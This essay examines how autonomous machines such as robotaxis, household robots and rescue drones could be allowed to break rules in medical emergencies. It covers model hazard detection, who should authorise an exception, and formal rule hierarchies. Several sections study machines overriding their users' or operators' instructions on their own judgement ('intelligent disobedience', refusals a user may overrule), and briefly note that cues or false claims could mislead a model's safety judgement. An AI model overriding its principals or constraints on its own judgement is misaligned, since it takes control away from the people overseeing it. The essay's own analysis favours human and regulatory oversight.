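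The researchers found the same pattern when they tested four of the models on 25 pairs of real photographs, but only one pair showed a medical emergency. Real rescues can also produce worse pictures. *HorusEye* (2026) points out that fog, smoke and thermal cameras produce images unlike the clean, well-lit photographs on which developers typically train these models. People also mistake false emergencies for real ones. In October 2023, firefighters in New York and Seoul responded to apparent fires that were fireplace videos on a screen.

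Models may struggle partly because they confuse the unusual with the dangerous. Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard or Anomaly?*, labelled 610 generated images separately for whether they were unusual and whether they were dangerous, then tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4.1 found 90% of the hazards, and 80% of its hazard warnings were correct. Judging both qualities at once was harder, and even the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, got 23% of the labels wrong.

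The test included two Google models. Without examples to follow, the newer one, Gemini 3 Flash, was clearly better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, getting 24% of labels wrong compared with 31%. With examples, the error rates were 23% and 25%, and the two models recognised hazards equally well.

Indukuri and colleagues also tested models on the 2025 images with a prompt that defined hazards and oddities separately. The models were significantly more accurate on average than with the original question, so its wording had caused some of the overreaction. But changing the wording was not a reliable fix. The prompt with worked examples, which had been best for hazards on the researchers' own images, did poorly on the 2025 images, and models still mistook ketchup for blood.

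Neither study tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026, which are far more capable than any of these, so the error rates are probably out of date. A better model would surely recognise a cinema screen, but a sleeping man and an unconscious one can look identical in a photograph, and then no model can tell them apart from the picture alone. The machine has to speak to the man, watch him for longer or measure something else.

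### From noticing danger to acting on it

A robot has continuous video, so it might detect a danger as it develops. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three small open models and 34,912 frames that robots had recorded while moving among people and obstacles. The models had to classify each moment as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. "Unsafe" mostly meant that a person or obstacle was within about half a metre of the robot.

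The best accuracy was 73%, but a program that always answered "safe" would have scored 72%. No model in any configuration recognised more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames.

The models appeared to do better at warning in advance. The best configurations gave a warning before 84 of the 86 unsafe events. A model that warned constantly could do that too, so Farooq and colleagues also counted the warnings that left enough time to stop but came no more than five seconds earlier than necessary. At most 19 of the 86 events had such a warning, and most warnings came too early. A robot that exceeded its limits at every warning would often do so before there was an emergency.

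These results came from models with no special training for the task, and the danger came from the robot's own movements, so the results may be weak evidence of how well a model can recognise a stranger in distress. The findings on confidence probably matter more for rescue, because an exception that depends on the probability of an emergency needs a trustworthy estimate of it, and a model's own confidence may not provide one. The Qwen model was usually more confident when it was right, but InternVL, when it had only camera images, tended to be more confident when it was wrong.

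Even if part of a robot's software registers a danger, the robot may not respond to it. In *Beyond Behaviour*, Vo and Phung (2026) tested three robot-control models on 1,506 videos in which a household robot causes harm, for example by starting a kitchen fire or stabbing someone. They always instructed the models to complete the household task. The parts of the models that process images and language reacted when the harm appeared, although much of that reaction seems to have been to movement on the screen. The part that generates actions reacted less. In most settings, the first movement it generated was towards the danger.

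A rescuer also moves towards danger, so the direction of movement alone proves little. Vo and Phung also had no calm scenes for comparison, and they caution that the experiment can't show whether the danger changed the movement at all. They suggest that the models may have just carried on with the task. In the kitchen, a robot's vision software could similarly register the man on the floor while its arms keep loading the dishwasher.

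### Danger, urgency and usefulness

Most of these tests measure only whether a machine can recognize a dangerous scene. But before it uses a rescue exception, a machine has to judge that someone is in danger, that the danger is time-critical, and that its own action would help. If it is 80% sure of each judgment, given that the earlier ones are correct, it is only about 51% sure that the rescue makes sense.

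In the Austin calls, about 3% of the sleepers went to hospital, but not everyone who needs a hospital needs one within minutes. In the Swiss ambulance study, 14% of patients had an urgent procedure soon after they arrived. If that share held for the sleepers who went to hospital, only about one Austin call in 240 would be time-critical. The true share could well be higher, since people who can't be woken are probably sicker than the average ambulance patient. People also find urgency hard to judge, as the Swiss crews' needless siren runs showed, and a cabin camera provides much less information than a crew has.

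Even when a machine correctly identifies an emergency, its action may not help. The drone's software might correctly conclude that the swimmer is drowning and has less than a minute. But if she has already lost consciousness, she can't hold on to a float, and the drone would do better to hover above her and guide the lifeguard. In the kitchen, chest compressions help only if the man's heart has stopped, so a robot that can't tell whether he is breathing normally has no good basis for starting them.

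This last judgement may be the easiest for the robotaxi, because it doesn't require reading anyone's face. If the dispatcher shares the ambulance's position, the car can compare its own arrival time with the ambulance's using simple arithmetic.

Choi and colleagues came closest to testing this kind of judgement when they asked the models what emergency response each scene needed. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 1, and the averages ranged from 0.46 to 0.77. One of the worse answers, about a small girl playing with a hot kettle, recommended checking that the kettle was plugged in. Larger models in the same family generally gave better advice but weren't consistently better at avoiding false alarms, so a model may give good advice about a fire without being able to identify whether there is one. But the models were asked what people in general should do, which is easier than working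 out what a particular drone or laundry robot can do.

### False claims of emergency

A passenger can also tell the car that she is ill. Her report is often the best evidence available, because a camera can't detect chest pain. But if a claim of illness is enough to trigger an exception, healthy people may lie to get a faster ride or a trip outside the permitted area.

Suppose, again hypothetically, that one trip in 10,000 involves a real emergency and that one passenger in 1,000 would invent one to arrive sooner. Even if every passenger with a real emergency reported it, ten claims out of eleven would be false. A sensor's false-alarm rate stays roughly constant as long as conditions do, but false claims would probably become more common once people learned that claims worked.

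A machine that judges emergencies for itself could still be fooled. Hinojosa, Grange and Ghanem (2026) found in *SAVeS* that simple cues can change a vision-language model's safety judgement even when the scene stays the same. Designers should therefore expect some people to try to mislead the software.

The natural defence against a false claim is an independent check by another sensor or a person. This delays help for honest patients, but the delay is small in the robotaxi because the car can drive towards the hospital at the legal speed during the check. If the check takes a minute, a passenger who could have been travelling at 65 km/h instead of 50 loses about 14 seconds. The man on the kitchen floor and the swimmer would each lose the whole minute, and the swimmer can't wait that long.

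A company can also make false claims less rewarding by limiting the exception to trips to an emergency department that is expecting the passenger, which are of little use to someone late for a flight. Charging people for false claims is riskier, because a passenger who expects to be fined if she is wrong may not report chest pain.

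## Who should decide: the machine, its user or a remote operator?

If the woman in the robotaxi asks it to hurry, who decides whether it may exceed the speed limit? It could be the car's software, the woman herself, or a company employee who can see her through the cabin camera. Each option has defenders, but most of them were considering crashes and traffic jams rather than medical emergencies.

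### What the Law Commissions asked

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (November 2018) consulted the British public on rule-breaking by automated vehicles. It asked whether they should ever mount the pavement to avoid a collision, to let an emergency vehicle pass, to keep traffic moving or for any other reason. It also asked about speeding, but only within the margin that police tolerated. Police guidance recommended a fixed penalty only for drivers who exceeded the limit by at least 10% plus 2 mph, or 35 mph in a 30 mph zone.

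The Commissions' analysis of the 178 responses, also called *Automated Vehicles* (2019), shows that respondents were divided. Of the 124 who answered the pavement question, 56% would let a vehicle mount the pavement to let an emergency vehicle pass, 52% to avoid a collision and 37% to keep traffic moving. Of the 123 who answered the speeding question, about half opposed any speeding and about half would accept it in limited cases. Nobody wanted automated vehicles to go well over the limit, at least for now on ordinary roads.

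Motorists were more relaxed. In January 2019 the RAC, a motoring organisation, polled 2,201 of them about speeding within the police margin. 85% accepted this in the interests of safety, 75% to avoid braking sharply at a lower limit and 68% to keep traffic moving. People who are mostly pedestrians may well feel differently. In a far smaller poll by Disability Equality Scotland, 28 people, or 80% of those who answered, thought automated vehicles should never mount the pavement.

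None of these questions was about rescue. Letting an ambulance past helps someone else's rescue, and the RAC's example of speeding for safety was overtaking quickly to avoid a collision. The police margin would also barely help the woman in the robotaxi. Where the limit is 50 km/h, her car could drive at about 58, saving one minute on the six-kilometre trip instead of 1.7. The International Underwriting Association, an insurers' body, came closest to her case, accepting speeding to complete a safe overtake but not at a user's request.

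The answers are also nearly eight years old and predate the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, but the arguments people gave are still useful.

### Leaving every exception to a person

London's Metropolitan Police told the Commissions that a vehicle "should always be programmed to obey all relevant law". The user-in-charge would decide whether to depart from it. The Commissions use this term for someone in the vehicle who is qualified and fit to drive and can take over from the system.

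The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety (PACTS) took much the same view. It would allow an automated vehicle to exceed the speed limit only by small amounts for short periods, for instance on a slope. It thought it wrong to let a machine do what the law forbids human drivers to do, and expected the manufacturer to be liable if a car programmed to speed hit someone. PACTS also saw no need for a car to speed out of danger, because a well-programmed car should not get into that danger. It would have the user-in-charge take over to let an emergency vehicle pass.

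PACTS's arguments against speeding apply to rescue except for the last one, since careful driving can't prevent a passenger's heart attack. The position is also practical, because a regulator can easily check that a car never speeds, and a named person is responsible whenever somebody breaks the limit.

Leaving every exception to a person on board would work quite well if the woman's husband were beside her in a car with a steering wheel. He could take over at the next safe place to stop, drive as fast as he dared and explain himself to the police. But she is ill and alone in a robotaxi, which has no user-in-charge and may have no steering wheel. The Commissions did not expect remote operators to count as users-in-charge either, so the rule would allow no exceptions in her case.

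### The same latitude as a human driver

Insurers and several law firms wanted automated vehicles to have the same options as human drivers, at least when mounting the pavement. Direct Line thought the general principles for human drivers should also apply to automated vehicles. The law firm Burges Salmon saw no reason to stop an automated vehicle from doing anything people may expect or require of a human driver. Stewarts Law, another firm, argued that vehicles that could never mount the pavement would struggle to share the road with emergency vehicles.

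If a robotaxi were treated the same as a human driver, it would not clearly be allowed to speed in an emergency, because even a husband speeding to hospital with his wife has only an uncertain defence. PACTS used equal treatment as an argument against speeding. The Association of British Insurers, which wanted the same pavement rules for everyone, opposed speeding by automated vehicles for now. The robotaxi would have a stronger case for driving on a footpath, because one British statute excuses drivers who do so to save a life. However, people on a footpath are even less prepared for a car than people crossing a road.

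The same rule can also work differently for a machine. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, point out that police and prosecutors overlook many small breaches by human drivers and never learn of many others. An automated vehicle records its speed continuously, so every speeding breach can be found. The authorities must then either prosecute them all, treating automated vehicles more harshly than human drivers, or say openly which breaches they will ignore, which amounts to writing an exception.

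Burges Salmon noted that road traffic law often excuses a driver who had "reasonable cause", but that applying this simple phrase involves very complicated decisions. A company that wanted the same latitude for its cars would have to write those decisions into software.

### A goal that public bodies set

Reed and colleagues would have elected governments decide what automated vehicles should aim for, and let the vehicles break a traffic rule when doing so lowers the total risk. They were building on *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černý and colleagues, 2020), the European Commission expert report that treats traffic rules as a means to safety. Its fourth recommendation gives policymakers three options when a rule gets in the way of safety:

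- change the rule, so that the vehicle can act safely without breaking it;
- have the vehicle hand control to a human, who decides whether to break it;
- let the vehicle break it, provided that it can explain why, and leave the courts to judge whether safety justified the breach.

The experts accept neither comfort nor efficiency as a reason. They also want a record of each case, and they would involve a human only if that person has enough time, information and training. (They cite a simulator study in which drivers had two seconds to react when the automation failed before a curve. None of them kept the car on the road.)

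Reed and colleagues doubt that a list of exceptions could ever cover the variety of real traffic, or that a car could learn from examples why a rule matters. They propose an "ethical goal function", a formula for scoring how good or bad each outcome is. The car would estimate the likely results of its options, score them with the formula and pick the best. Governments would write the formula after public consultation, test it in simulation and revise it as evidence came in. The formula could differ between countries. Manufacturers could still make their cars feel sporty or comfortable, but only within the formula's bounds.

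Whether the robotaxi speeds for the woman inside depends almost entirely on whether the formula counts illness. Under the cautious assumptions of the six-kilometre example, speeding for a typical ambulance patient saves about 17 lives per million trips and causes at most about one death. If the formula counts only harm from crashes, speeding adds harm and has no benefit, so the car never speeds. If it counts every death equally, the car speeds. The car would still speed if the formula gave a death it causes five times the weight of one it fails to prevent, because 17 is more than five. Reed and colleagues want road safety to be the main goal, but a heart attack in the back seat isn't obviously a matter of road safety, so a government would have to state explicitly whether the formula counts it.

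They also think it would be hard to reserve the formula for emergencies, because someone would have to describe in advance situations that nobody expects. If the formula ran all the time, the car would need no separate trigger for a rescue, because it would drive faster as its estimate of the danger to the passenger rose. But other people on the road would have no way of knowing why it was speeding up. Reed and colleagues stress that a car should be predictable, and cite a finding that automated vehicles were 4.8 times as likely as human-driven ones to be hit from behind, probably in part because of where and when they stop. It is much easier for a pedestrian to learn that robotaxis always keep to 50 than that they usually do.

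Users would not be able to change the formula. Other researchers had suggested an "ethical knob" that would let passengers choose whether the car puts them first, puts others first or treats everyone alike. Reed and colleagues reject it, partly because a passenger's selfish setting could kill a pedestrian who would otherwise have lived. A woman with crushing chest pain shouldn't have this control, because she would have a strong reason to put herself first.

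They wrongly predicted that automated vehicles would remain unrealistic on public roads without such formulas or a complete overhaul of traffic rules. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports that the company had a fleet of 3,000 cars by February 2026. Ordinary driving evidently doesn't need a government's list of values. Rescue might, because it deliberately moves risk from one person to another, and only one of the two is a robotaxi company's customer.

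### Letting the user overrule a refusal

Marija Slavkovik and colleagues' *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* gives the user more power. They regard machines as tools that carry out people's wishes and are sometimes wrong. A machine may refuse an order, but it must give its reasons, and for some reasons the user may then insist:

| Why the machine refuses | May the user overrule it? |
|---|---|
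| It cannot do the task | No |
| The task is unsafe for the user | Yes |
| The task is unsafe for the surroundings, including other people | No |
| The task is unsafe for the machine | In an emergency |
| The task is unethical | Yes |
| The task is antisocial | Yes |
| The task is illegal | Yes |
| The task is inefficient | In an emergency |

A user who insists on something illegal has to understand that it breaks a rule and accept liability for it. Danger to other people is different because they cannot consent to the risk. In one example, a robot taxi refuses to make an illegal U-turn to reach a hospital, and the passenger forces it to turn.

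The table gives two conflicting answers for the woman with chest pain, whose case seems to match that example exactly. Under one row she may insist that the car drive at 65 km/h in a 50 zone, because that is illegal, but under another she may not, because it is also unsafe for other people. Slavkovik and colleagues don't explain which row takes precedence, though their point about consent suggests that the safety of others should. Most traffic rules exist to protect other people, so a passenger could then overrule the car only when a rule happened to be protecting nobody, such as a ban on U-turns on an empty road, and the car would first have to confirm that the road was empty.

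The consent-based approach works less well in the kitchen case. The force cap protects the man on the floor, who could accept the risk for himself if he were awake. Because he is unconscious, he can neither give the order nor insist on it. If a neighbour gives the order, the man counts as one of the other people whom the robot may not endanger, so the robot has to refuse to give the chest compressions that might save him. The approach therefore needs a provision for people who cannot consent.

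Passing liability to the passenger looks unwise too. She is frightened and in pain, and doesn't know how likely a car at 65 is to hit somebody, so a court might well doubt that she had agreed to anything. If the car killed a cyclist, his family would have a claim against a heart patient who might be unable to pay, while the company that built in the higher speed would escape liability. Like a fine for false claims, the liability might also deter an honest passenger from asking for help.

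It would be safer to give her the opposite power, to refuse a fast trip. She shares the danger of a crash, and she may know that her pain comes from a panic attack. If she refuses wrongly, she loses a minute or two of her own time and puts nobody else at risk.

How a car refuses also matters. Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, asked people to rate robots' responses to risky orders. In one scenario, a supervisor tells a robot to carry an overloaded crate. The robot can obey, refuse with an expression of concern, or refuse and offer to fetch a dolly. People trusted robots most when they offered an alternative. The participants were reading about a crate, not experiencing a medical emergency, but the finding plausibly applies to robotaxis too. A car that says "I can't go faster, but an ambulance will meet us in four minutes" helps the passenger more than one that only apologizes.

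### Intelligent disobedience

*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, by the computer scientist Reuth Mirsky, comes closest to proposing a rescue exception that the machine itself controls. Mirsky ranks machines from level 0 (no autonomy) to level 5 (full autonomy) and describes what disobedience would mean at each level. A level 4 machine operates on its own within constraints, so it disobeys by breaking one. For example, a warehouse robot might cross its fence to carry explosives away from a fire, or an automated vehicle might break the speed limit because its passenger is having a medical crisis.

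Before it overrides anyone, the machine goes through five steps from earlier work by Mirsky and Peter Stone. In the robotaxi they would go roughly like this:

1. The car keeps its standing goals in view, including the passenger's safety.
2. It works out what she wants now, which is to get to a hospital.
3. It infers how she expects to get there, probably by the usual route at the usual speed.
4. It checks whether that plan is consistent with the goals, and finds that she might die on the way.
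5. It looks for a way to resolve the conflict, by suggesting another plan, asking her a question or, if necessary, overriding an instruction.

The fifth step helps because it puts lawful alternatives first, so the car would suggest meeting an ambulance before it considered speeding. The first step creates a problem, because if the standing goals include pedestrian safety, speeding conflicts with one of them, and the five steps don't provide a way to weigh one person's safety against another's.

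They were designed for guide robots, where that problem seldom arises. When a guide dog refuses to cross a road, it makes its handler safer and endangers nobody. If the dog is wrong, they both wait at the kerb for a few seconds, whereas a car that speeds by mistake puts strangers at risk.

Mirsky is more cautious than the speeding example suggests. The paper describes the deliberation needed at level 4 as beyond current technology. It recommends that researchers begin with machines whose goals match those of the people they work with, define clear boundaries, and leave ultimate control with human designers. It also warns that people could exploit a machine's ability to disobey to get round its safeguards, so that ability needs its own safeguard. A robotaxi on a public street would be a poor place to start by Mirsky's own test, because its goals can't match those of both the passenger, who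 wants speed, and the cyclist ahead, who doesn't.

### Asking a remote operator

Germany's much-amended road traffic act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), already lets a person approve unusual manoeuvres by driverless cars from a distance. It calls this person the *Technische Aufsicht*, or technical supervisor. When a car could continue only by breaking traffic law, it must first stop in a minimal risk condition, then propose a manoeuvre and send data about the situation. The supervisor may approve the manoeuvre if the data are good enough to judge it and it wouldn't endanger road safety. If the supervisor orders something that would endanger people, the car must refuse and stop. The car's owner must keep a record of each intervention.

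This procedure is a sensible way to get past a broken-down lorry, but it wouldn't help the woman with chest pain. Her car can lawfully keep driving, though too slowly for her emergency, so the procedure never begins. Even if it did, the car would have to stop first, and the supervisor could not approve a speed that endangers road safety. A rescue version would need a different trigger. It would also have to let the car keep moving while the supervisor decides and define how much added danger is acceptable.

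American companies give their remote staff less power over speed than that would require. Waymo told Ed Markey, a US senator investigating the industry, that its staff had never moved a robotaxi remotely on American roads, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). At most, some of them can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph. Tesla told the senator that its staff occasionally drive cars remotely at up to 10 mph, techyes (2026) reports. Aurora wrote in a reply published by Markey's office that its self-driving trucks follow a remote suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so.

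All the companies said that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice, but Senator Markey's office (2026) concluded that a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo casts doubt on these assurances. Before operators could authorise speeding, somebody would have to test whether the car ignores dangerous advice, because that would be the last protection for a cyclist the operator hadn't noticed.

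Delay on the link is tolerable when the remote operator only answers yes or no. Particle.news' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for U.S. Robotaxis, Says Humans Don't Drive* gives Waymo's median one-way delay as about 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 from those abroad. At 65 km/h a car covers 4.5 metres in 250 milliseconds, which would be dangerous if the operator were steering. The operator takes much longer than that to decide, but this delays the passenger by only seconds if the car keeps driving towards the hospital in the meantime.

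A lost connection is more serious. Under the German rule, the car has to stop when the radio link fails, which could leave a heart patient alone on the street with no way to call anyone. On a rescue trip, it would be better if the permission lapsed, so that the car slowed to the ordinary limit and kept going to the hospital. Links are also most likely to fail in a blackout or a flood, when many people need help at once. A company that relies on remote approval should assume that approval will sometimes be unavailable.

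Remote operators' workload depends on how the company organises the job. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at a time in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. The hypothetical cabin detector from the discussion of false alarms would send them about 5,000 alarms a week, or 30 an hour. If each alarm took five minutes, it would occupy two or three assistants on average, so Waymo could handle the alarms except during a citywide crisis.

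Giving operators enough practice is harder. Only about 48 of those alarms would be real each week. Keeping 70 seats filled day and night takes nearly 300 full-time staff, so if they shared the alarms equally, each would meet a real emergency about once every six weeks. By then they would have dismissed a hundred alarms set off by sleeping passengers, and could easily dismiss the real one too. Each member of a dedicated team of about 20, enough to keep five seats filled, would see two real emergencies a week and would probably judge them better.

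Remote operators would also need different training. Waymo checks its assistants' driving records, criminal background, drug use, colour vision and spatial ability. These checks suit people who advise a car about a closed road, but they don't test whether someone can tell a heart attack from indigestion. Remote operators therefore only partly meet the European experts' condition that a human decision-maker needs enough time, information and training. They have time and can see the passenger and the road, but they may lack medical training and may not know where the nearest ambulance is.

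### Whether a dispatcher is better placed

Emergency dispatchers routinely question frightened callers about symptoms, and they can usually see which ambulance is free and how soon it could arrive. They already decide how urgently a crew should travel. In California they can also order robotaxis out of an area, so the companies there have a channel for taking dispatchers' instructions.

A dispatcher doesn't need to know how well the car drives at 65 km/h, because the company and its regulator could settle beforehand which streets and speeds it can handle. During the call, the dispatcher would decide only whether the passenger's condition is urgent and whether the car would get her to treatment sooner than an ambulance. The car would still refuse or slow down if it met fog or a crowd. This division gives each decision to whoever has the relevant information, and it prevents the company, which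 might want to advertise fast trips to hospital, from granting the permission itself.

There are objections to letting dispatchers decide. They are busy, and would have to manage a robotaxi while other callers wait. Dispatchers also tend to assume the worst when unsure, as Austin's do with sleeping passengers, and somebody listening to a woman in pain will find it hard to say no. A fixed list of questions with a threshold set in advance would help with that. The dispatcher would also need legal authority to let a car exceed the limit, and a city might hesitate to accept the liability.

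A dispatcher could also help in the kitchen by looking at the man through the robot's camera, asking the robot to tilt the view towards his chest, and telling it to start compressions if he wasn't breathing normally. Dispatchers do much the same when a relative calls, but a relative can feel for breath and a robot may not be able to. If the line were dead, the robot would have only its maker's instructions. The swimmer can't wait for a dispatcher, because explaining which part of the lake she is in would take most of her minute. This is another reason to leave that decision to the lifeguard.

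## How could a rescue exception be written down?

A dispatcher can approve a fast trip to hospital in one sentence, but the exception in the car's software must specify which limit changes, to what value, under what conditions and for how long.

Engineers have several methods for writing traffic rules that a car can check. Most were developed for everyday conflicts, such as a broken-down van blocking a lane, so it helps to try them on the six-kilometre trip. The speed limit is 50 km/h, and the car has three plans: drive at 50 and arrive in 7.2 minutes, at 65 and arrive in 5.5, or at 80 and arrive in 4.5. Suppose the exception is meant to make the car choose 65 in a confirmed emergency and 50 otherwise.

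### An exception inside the rule

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about how things change over time. Its operator G means "at every moment", so if *v* is the car's speed in km/h, the speed limit becomes

G(*v* ≤ 50)

A program can check any planned or recorded trip against this formula. The plan at 50 satisfies it and the other two don't.

Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, divide each rule into a premise and a conclusion, and treat exceptions as part of the premise. If *E* stands for a confirmed emergency, the speed limit with a rescue exception becomes

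G(not *E* ⇒ *v* ≤ 50)

The formula limits the car to 50 only when there is no emergency. In an emergency it sets no speed limit, so a plan at 180 would satisfy it, just as the plan at 80 does.

Manas and Paschke, in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, put the exception in the conclusion instead. Their basic rule is that a car at a red light must stop before the line. They add an alternative with "or": the car may cross the line if a priority vehicle, such as an ambulance, is behind it. The same construction for speed gives

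G(*v* ≤ 50 or (*E* and *v* ≤ 65))

The second version lets the car drive at 65 in an emergency, but never at 80. The important difference is that it replaces the usual limit with a higher one, whereas the first version suspends the limit.

The "or" also means that the formula permits the car to use the exception but doesn't require it to. Manas and Paschke altered one of their test scenes so that the car stays behind the line and the emergency vehicle runs into it. They count this as a violation, but the car still satisfies their formula as printed, because stopping at the red light remains one of the two alternatives. That looks like a mistake in a rule about making way for ambulances, but the authors want a permission for rescue, since the car may have good reasons to hold back.

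The formula depends on *E* being accurate. Manas and Paschke assume that the car has detected the exceptional situation correctly, but they warn that it may not have. Their program also took about 2.7 seconds on average to check a rule, during which a car at 65 km/h travels 49 metres. They suggest running the check only when there is some sign of an exception, such as a priority vehicle nearby.

Exceptions can also conflict with each other. Suppose another exception requires the robotaxi to pull in and stop when an ambulance comes up behind, and the ambulance is on its way to somebody else. If different people wrote the two exceptions, the rules may not settle whether the robotaxi should stop or continue at 65. A paper in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) proposes defeasible deontic logic for traffic rules with exceptions. In this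 logic of obligations and permissions, one rule can defeat another, so the people writing the exceptions can state which one takes priority. They still have to anticipate each conflict, and ten exceptions make 45 pairs to consider.

### One tag for the whole emergency

Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022) took a broader approach in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*. They went through all 307 rules of the UK Highway Code by hand and wrote 313 rules for a program that a car can consult. The car sends the program its intentions and its beliefs about the road. The program returns a list of actions, labelled "must" if the law requires them and "should" if the Code only advises them.

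Each rule is also tagged "standard" or "emergency" and applies only if the car reports the same context. A rule to keep to 50 that was tagged "standard" would apply to the woman's trip. If the car reported an emergency, that rule would no longer apply, and all three plans would be acceptable.

Most of the other rules would stop applying too, because very few rules in the Code apply in emergencies. A permission to speed could also unintentionally remove rules about signals or overtaking. For the car to drive at 65 but otherwise behave normally, somebody would have to write a new emergency rule for speed and copy over every standard rule that should still hold. A narrower tag, such as "confirmed medical trip", would be safer if it affected only the speed rule.

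Some of the rules worth copying are only recommendations. Collenette and colleagues tested one simulated car that obeyed every recommendation and another, which they called "morally bankrupt", that obeyed only the "must" rules. The second car stopped at red lights but turned right in front of oncoming traffic. Its driving was technically legal, but they would have failed it in a driving test.

The program doesn't check whether its recommendations conflict, and it assumes the car's reports about its situation are true. Collenette and colleagues mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars behaved differently during tests. A robotaxi company might likewise be tempted to overreport emergencies, which is a good reason for the tag to come from a dispatcher.

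### What "necessary" means to a computer

Laws often leave exceptions vague. California excuses breaches that are "necessary" for safety, and the French rule quoted by Morignot and Nashashibi lets vehicles leave the roadway in an "absolute emergency". A judge can interpret these words afterwards, but a car needs a test it can apply during the trip.

Engineers have put numbers on some vague terms. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes how researchers worked with legal experts on the German duty to keep a "sufficient" distance. They drew on court interpretations and a rule of thumb that the distance in metres should be half the speed in km/h, or 25 metres at 50 km/h. Other researchers studied hundreds of human lane changes to find out how far a car can drift before it interferes with neighbouring vehicles.

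"Necessary" is harder to define this way, because nobody has records of hundreds of robotaxi rescues. A rule could instead count speeding as necessary only if it gets the passenger to treatment at least one minute sooner than any lawful option would. The minute is arbitrary, but a regulator can see it and argue about it. Driving at 65 instead of 50 saves the woman's car 1.7 minutes, so speeding would meet the test unless an ambulance can meet the car on the way.

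Another option is to keep the vague word and let a language model interpret it in each case. Manas and colleagues warn that such models may invent rules, misread exceptions or reach inconsistent conclusions. Models have improved a lot since then, but a regulator approving the exception would still want to know beforehand what the car will do, and that is hard to predict from a rule that allows "whatever the model considers necessary".

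### Ranking the rules

Writing out every exception is tedious, so many engineers rank the rules instead. When a car can't follow all of them, a rule hierarchy determines which it breaks first. In *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022) rank plans by which rules they satisfy. With three rules there are eight ranks, from 1 for a plan that satisfies all of them to 8 for a plan that satisfies none.

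The woman's trip might have these three rules: don't hit anyone, reach the hospital within six minutes, and keep to 50. Collision avoidance comes first, but the other two could go in either order. Assuming that none of the plans leads to a collision, the ranks are:

| Plan | Arrival | Rank if the hospital outranks the speed limit | Rank if the speed limit outranks the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
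| 50 km/h | 7.2 min | 3 | 2 |
| 65 km/h | 5.5 min | 2 | 3 |
| 80 km/h | 4.5 min | 2 | 3 |

Veer and colleagues give each rule more weight than all the rules below it combined. The car therefore speeds if getting to the hospital quickly ranks above the speed limit, and otherwise never does. If getting there quickly also ranked above obeying red lights, lane markings and one-way signs, the car would break all of those rules to arrive in six minutes instead of seven.

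Someone has to decide which rules take priority. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes a method developed at the self-driving company nuTonomy. A rulebook can leave two rules unranked, and developers then settle the remaining ambiguities. Censi and colleagues would ideally have national regulations set the priorities after public debate. If those regulations left rescue and the speed limit unranked, a company's engineers would decide whether its cars speed for sick passengers.

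One of their examples shows that a company might put avoiding fault first. A car can't avoid a crash, and the rulebook makes it hit an obstacle in its own lane instead of swerving into an oncoming vehicle, because it would be at fault for hitting the vehicle. A rulebook built around fault would probably never let the car speed for the woman, because the company would be at fault if the speeding car hit a cyclist, but not if she died of a heart attack while the car kept to its speed limit.

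### How far to break a rule

The ranking doesn't distinguish between driving at 65 and at 80, since both plans break the speed limit and satisfy the other two rules. Censi and colleagues therefore measure how badly a plan breaks each rule, and discuss three ways to do so for a speed limit. The simplest gives 0 for keeping the limit and 1 for breaking it, so a car that is already speeding doesn't get a worse score for going faster.

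Their second measure is the time spent above the limit, which gives the wrong answer on the woman's trip. The car would be above the limit for 5.5 minutes at 65 and only 4.5 minutes at 80, so it would choose 80. The third measure multiplies that time by the amount over the limit. This gives 5.5 × 15, or about 83, at 65 and 4.5 × 30 = 135 at 80, so the car chooses 65.

Minimum-violation planning combines a ranking with measures like these. In the textbook version in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023), each rule has a penalty and the planner looks for the plan with the smallest total penalty. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) starts with every rule in force and relaxes the lowest-ranked ones first if no plan satisfies them all. In one of its scenarios, with parked vehicles and pedestrians, the car could keep every rule except the one setting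 a minimum speed.

If the speed limit is the lowest-ranked rule on the woman's trip, the planner would relax it just enough to arrive in six minutes at 60 km/h, which seems reasonable. But if the hospital were 12 kilometres away, the same three rules would send the car through the city at 120 km/h, as long as the planner predicted no collision. The deadline determines the speed, and whoever wrote it may not have considered speed.

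### When a tiny chance outranks everything

Suppose the car has no deadline but must reach the hospital as soon as possible. If this goal ranks above the speed limit, saving even a hundredth of a second justifies any amount of speeding. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, point out that strict rankings are oversensitive in this way. To fix this, they group violations into bands, so that plans in the same band count as equal and the next rule decides between them.

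Grouping arrival times into two-minute bands works well at first. The plans at 65 and 80 both arrive in four to six minutes, so the car uses the speed limit to choose between them and picks 65. It rejects the plan at 50, which would take six to eight minutes.

If the hospital is 600 metres further away, driving at 65 takes 6.1 minutes, which falls in the same band as the 7.9 minutes at 50. Only the plan to drive at 80, which takes just under five minutes, is still in the better band, so the car chooses it. Bands remove the oversensitivity within each band but not at the edges.

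Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, deals with tiny chances more directly. Each rule gets a measure of risk and a threshold, and its violation is

max(risk − threshold, 0)

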